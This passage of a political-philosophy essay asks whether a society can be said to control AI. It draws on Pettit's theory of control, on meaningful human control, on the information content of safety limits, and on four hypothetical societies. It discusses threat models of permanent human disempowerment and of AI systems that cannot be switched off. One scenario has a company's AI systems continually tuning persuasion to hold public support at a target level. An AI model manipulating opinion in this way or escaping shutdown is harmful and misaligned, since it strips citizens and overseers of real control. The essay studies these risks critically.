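The philosopher Philip Pettit's definition excludes such cases because it requires influence that imposes a direction. *Theorems and Models in Political Theory* (Ingham, 2015) repeats his example of a man who stands in a junction waving his hands. The man influences the traffic but only causes chaos, whereas a police officer who does the same imposes a pattern on the traffic and so controls it. *Democratic control* (Pettit, 2013) applies the idea to government. People control the state to the extent that each of them has effective influence over it and this influence pushes it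 in a direction they find acceptable. Pettit's book *On the People's Terms*, which includes this chapter, also requires that every citizen have an equal share in the control. Anna and Ben have equal influence over their office, but they push it to a temperature that neither of them likes.

The third definition comes from debates about autonomous weapons, in which people wanted "meaningful human control" but disagreed about what it was. In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for it. The system must respond to the relevant human reasons, and its actions must be traceable to at least one person who understands the system and can answer for what it does. Under these conditions, human approval of each action is neither necessary nor sufficient for control.

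In May 2026, on the anniversary of the 1980 Gwangju massacre, Starbucks Korea promoted a "tank" tumbler with a slogan that many Koreans took as mockery of the country's pro-democracy movement. Chin and colleagues recount that an AI tool had reportedly produced the slogan. Seven people took part in a four-stage approval process, but some signed without opening the attachments, and somebody reportedly added the slogan later without sending it for approval. Despite all these people's involvement, the obvious reason for not running the advertisement did not affect the outcome.

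Meaningful human control is easier to apply to one system than to a society. A company's chatbot can meet both conditions for such control if it follows the company's reasons and its managers answer for the results, even though nobody outside the company had a say. Every AI system in a country could meet them while the country moved in a direction nobody intended, because each system would be responding to different people's reasons. One could require the systems to respond to society's reasons instead, but somebody would then have to decide what those reasons are.

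### Why limits might be enough

Under Chin and colleagues' definition, a goal can be a single desired state of the world or a set of them. A limit defines such a set, for example every future in which no AI system helps anybody start an epidemic. A society that chooses and enforces this limit has therefore set a goal and achieved it. It has also done part of what Ashby's controller does, which is to decide which outcomes count as success.

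Chin and colleagues give the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light, as an example of something humanity has controlled in this way. Scientists noticed that chemicals called CFCs, used in refrigerators and spray cans, were thinning it. Governments agreed to ban CFCs and carried out the ban, and the layer is gradually recovering. They had to agree only on a harm, not on how many refrigerators people should own or how rich the world should become. Canguilhem thought agreeing on a harm was much easier than agreeing on an ideal.

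The harms that limits prevent may also matter more than anything else a society decides. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, distinguish three permanent losses: extinction, a collapse from which civilisation could never recover, and permanent disempowerment, in which humanity loses its influence over the long-term course of civilisation and every realistic means of regaining it. If a society's limits kept it safe from all three, later generations could correct its other mistakes.

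A free society also doesn't need a single direction. A government that decided which novels people should write with AI, or what they should ask it about God, would gain say over where AI was going at its citizens' expense. Pettit's police officer controls the traffic without choosing anybody's destination. Chin and colleagues make a similar point about a delivery company, which can get parcels delivered on time while leaving the driving to the drivers. They cite the philosopher Ezio Di Nucci, who argues that more control in one place often means less in another. For instance, a manager who directs every step of a researcher's work may never get the discovery he is paying for.

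An example in Pettit's *The Control Theory of Legitimacy* (2019) supports this side of the argument. Suppose you spend too much on impulsive weekends abroad, so you give a friend your passport and tell him to return it only at a week's notice. If you ask for it on a Friday evening and he refuses, he interferes with your plans but doesn't dominate you, because he is acting on your terms. Pettit thinks citizens can relate to their state in much the same way if they share equally in imposing constraints on it. He accepts that any such system, to be workable, leaves officials some discretion. If people can control a state by constraining it, it is hard to see why they couldn't control AI companies in the same way.

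### Who chooses within the limits?

The passport arrangement works because the friend has no plans of his own for the passport. AI companies do have plans, and they can follow any plan that stays within the limits. Even the ban on CFCs to protect the ozone layer allowed manufacturers to replace many of them with HFCs, which don't harm ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. Governments agreed to phase down HFCs only in 2016, 29 years after the original treaty.

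Ingham argues that Pettit confuses a policy that breaks no rule everybody accepts with a policy that everybody accepts. A student, for example, can accept a university's rules on marking and still reject the mark a professor gives him. Ingham shows how much the two can differ by imagining a government that must choose between three ways of organising society, *x*, *y* and *z*. The government prefers *z* to *x* and *x* to *y*, but it must not break any norm that both of its citizens accept.

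| | Citizen 1's norms | Citizen 2's norms | Options that the shared norms allow | Government's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | Efficiency (*x*, *y* or *z*); equal opportunity (*x* or *y*) | Efficiency; equal opportunity; merit (*y* only) | *x*, *y* | *x* |
| After | The same | Efficiency; helping the worst off (*x* only) | *x*, *y*, *z* | *z* |

At first citizen 2 finds *x* unacceptable, because she thinks merit requires *y*. Then she decides that only *x* is right, which is what the government is already doing. But she has given up the norm of equal opportunity, and efficiency is the only norm that both citizens still accept, so the government is now free to switch to *z*, which she has rejected all along. Ingham proves that a government under this kind of control must either respond perversely in some such cases or let one citizen's norms determine policy, as a dictator's would.

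Pettit gives a partial answer with a model in which shared norms restrict both which policies remain and how a government chooses among them. Citizens might insist on public hearings or a vote, and they could demand the same before an AI company made its biggest decisions. That would give them far more influence than a safety limit does, but the society would then be deciding who may set the direction of AI, which is more than regulating it. Most rules in force today restrict risks or require tests, and leave that decision to the companies.

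Pettit also proposes a "tough-luck test" of whether people have enough control over a state. If a zoning decision lowers the value of your house, and you have an equal share in controlling the authorities, you can regard the loss as bad luck, like storm damage. Otherwise you have reason to resent it as somebody else's will. Pettit was writing about states, but the test is useful for companies too. A translator who loses her work to AI could perhaps accept it as bad luck if she had shared in deciding how the country would use AI. If a company made the decision to please its shareholders, and the law just didn't forbid it, she has no reason to see it that way.

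The fact that humans would still be choosing does little to show that society is in control. *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (Bales, 2024) calls humanity disenfranchised to the extent that humans lack influence over the shape of civilisation, and it counts even a single dictator's whims as human influence. By this definition, humanity wouldn't be disenfranchised if one chief executive chose everything within the limits, but nearly everyone would have no say.

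### How much do the limits decide?

A simple calculation makes the point about choice within limits more exact. Information theory measures choices in bits, and one bit settles a choice between two equally likely possibilities. Ten bits therefore pick out one possibility from 2¹⁰, or 1,024. Suppose AI could take a country along any of 1,024 equally likely courses, and the country's limits leave 256 of them. Then

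settled by the limits = log₂(1,024 / 256) = **2 bits**

left to others = log₂(256) = **8 bits**

The limits exclude three-quarters of the courses but settle only a fifth of the choice, or 2 of its 10 bits. Companies, users, other countries and chance settle the other 8. To settle half the choice, the limits would have to exclude almost 97% of the courses, leaving just 32.

In practice the courses won't be equally likely, which can make the limits' share even smaller. If the companies had a 99% chance of staying inside the limits anyway, the limits would account for only −log₂(0.99), about 0.014 bits. Even a minimum standard that sounds strict has hardly any effect if every company already meets it.

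But bits don't measure importance. Suppose all 768 excluded courses end in human extinction, and the 256 permitted ones differ only in eight trivial yes-or-no details, such as whether AI assistants have regional accents. The limits then determine whether anybody survives, though they account for only 2 of the 10 bits. The count also depends on how finely somebody describes the possibilities. Adding another trivial yes-or-no detail to the permitted courses would double their number and give whoever chooses among them one more bit, but no more power worth having.

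The permitted courses could also differ greatly. In one, people might use AI to cure diseases and shorten the working week. In another, they might live comfortably but never again be able to change how AI runs their country. Sienicki and Sienicki would call the second course permanent disempowerment, which they think is possible even if people survive and prosper. Limits on weapons and cyberattacks wouldn't rule it out.

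A better measure would therefore be how much the permitted courses differ in what people care about. Suppose people score every course from 0 to 100, and all the excluded ones score 0. If the permitted courses score between 90 and 100, the limits have secured nearly everything that matters. If they score between 10 and 100, whoever chooses within the limits decides most of what matters. A parent and an investor might give very different scores, so the calculation can't settle the dispute. But it shows where people disagree, because those who think limits are enough must believe that every permitted course is at least tolerable.

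### Four societies

To judge whether a particular society is in control of AI, it can help to ask whether the society could have chosen otherwise and whether it would have got what it chose. The first question is about setting a goal, and the second is about achieving it. For example, we could imagine four countries where AI-run machines have taken over most of the care of old people, and ask whether each country could have had human carers instead.

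**Fixed inherited limits.** An earlier generation wrote limits on AI into a constitution that nobody can amend, and the limits work perfectly. They permit care machines, which companies supply. *democracy setup and control* (2007), a philosophy blog post, considers a similar case from Pettit, in which people set up an assembly chosen by lot because they expect it to reflect their wishes. The post argues that they have no further influence over what the assembly decides, so they controlled the process only "in the abstract". The founders of this country had that much control, but their grandchildren don't, so the country couldn't have chosen human carers and isn't in control. Someone who gives a friend their passport for a week can get it back, but the grandchildren didn't choose these limits and can't remove them.

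Chin and colleagues count the inability to change goals as a way of losing control, and they describe how AI could cause it. An AI system might be too expensive to replace, or it might run somewhere that nobody can switch it off. The inhabitants may still be content, and fixed limits prevent anyone from letting them drift downwards.

People could also vote themselves into this position. Pettit recalls the slave contract of ancient Rome, under which a foreigner could agree to become a slave in order to live in the city. The foreigner made the choice more or less freely but was in a master's power from then on. Some people now argue that AI should eventually succeed humanity. A society that voted to let AI set its goals for ever would be in much the same position as the foreigner, because it couldn't later choose differently.

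According to Pettit (2024), citizens control a constitution through its amendment procedures, which gives them some derived control over whatever the constitution imposes. He adds that they can control a government's conduct on standby as well as actively. A country could therefore leave the care of old people to companies for years because most people were satisfied, and still be in control of that care, since people could tighten the limits if they changed their minds. Each new rule that halves the number of equally likely courses settles another bit, so a society that keeps revising its limits can end up choosing a direction.

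A country with the power to revise its limits may still be unable to get human carers. If it bans care machines, it must also fund the training and pay of carers. It has to act in time, because after thirty years of machines there may be nobody left who can teach the work. It must also be able to reach a decision. Chin and colleagues observe that a government deadlocked on one subject has lost the ability to set goals there, even if it governs well otherwise. If an amendment needs two-thirds of the vote and the country always divides evenly, it can't change its limits in practice.

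Acting too quickly can be as harmful as deadlock. In another of Chin and colleagues' examples, the AI system that monitors a country's border starts to make too many errors. The government feels that it has lost control and sends troops to the border while engineers repair the system. The neighbouring country takes this for aggression, which may lead to a war over a fault that engineers could have fixed. The example shows why a society needs to know what effect its limits have before it changes them. It doesn't show that the government lacked the power to set goals, because being able to choose otherwise includes being able to choose something worse.

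Now suppose the country has the votes, money and time to revise its limits on AI, but its people get most of their news and advice from AI systems that belong to the maker of the care machines. They could vote for human carers and get them, but they never want to. The country seems to pass the test easily, as a school district would after its goal had drifted down to match its results. So we have to ask whether people could have come to want something else. Bales doesn't count it as disenfranchisement when AI influences civilisation by shaping people's preferences and beliefs, but he thinks it raises similar issues.

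Everybody's opinions have outside influences, so influence alone can't mean that people have lost control. Pettit distinguishes between influence and control. Suppose support for human carers would have been 40%, 55% or 70% without the company's systems. If the systems lower it by 10 points, it becomes 30%, 45% or 60%. The company has changed the result in the middle case, but the vote still depends on what people thought to begin with, and a large enough majority gets its way.

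Suppose instead that the systems measure opinion continually and adjust their persuasion to keep support at 45%. The vote then comes out the same from all three starting points. Public opinion is now the controlled variable in the company's loop, with 45% as its reference value, and the voters no longer control the outcome even though the law lets them choose it. Powers doubted that a society could control opinion this way, since it can't know what people think, but a company that reads millions of their conversations can make a good guess.

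There is much more evidence that companies' systems can influence opinion than that they can hold it at a chosen value. Chin and colleagues cite a 2023 field experiment with about 5,000 users of the social network X. Switching on its algorithmic feed, which selects posts for each user, made their political attitudes more conservative, and the change persisted after they returned to a chronological feed. AI can also show people more options, for example by telling them how another country trains its carers. A country whose people learned about such alternatives would have a better claim to be in control, even if it voted for the machines again.

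The last country debated the question thoroughly and voted for human care, but it can't enforce that choice. People use machines anyway, because foreign companies sell them cheaply and inspectors rarely see inside homes. This country could choose otherwise, and did. It meets the first of Chin and colleagues' conditions but can't sense what is happening or respond to it adequately, so it isn't in control of how it looks after its old people. The United Nations' development goals have a similar weakness, since governments agreed to them but nobody can compel a government to meet them.

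Failure can also damage a society's ability to set goals. Chin and colleagues describe an unemployed man who applies only for jobs far beyond his qualifications, until he is destitute and even modest goals are out of reach. Voters who never get what they vote for may also stop taking part. But a goal that a country can't yet enforce may give it a reason to acquire the means. The governments that banned CFCs set up a fund to help poorer countries comply. This country could train carers, subsidise families who employ them, and negotiate with the countries that export the machines. All of these would help its old people more than voting for the same goal again.
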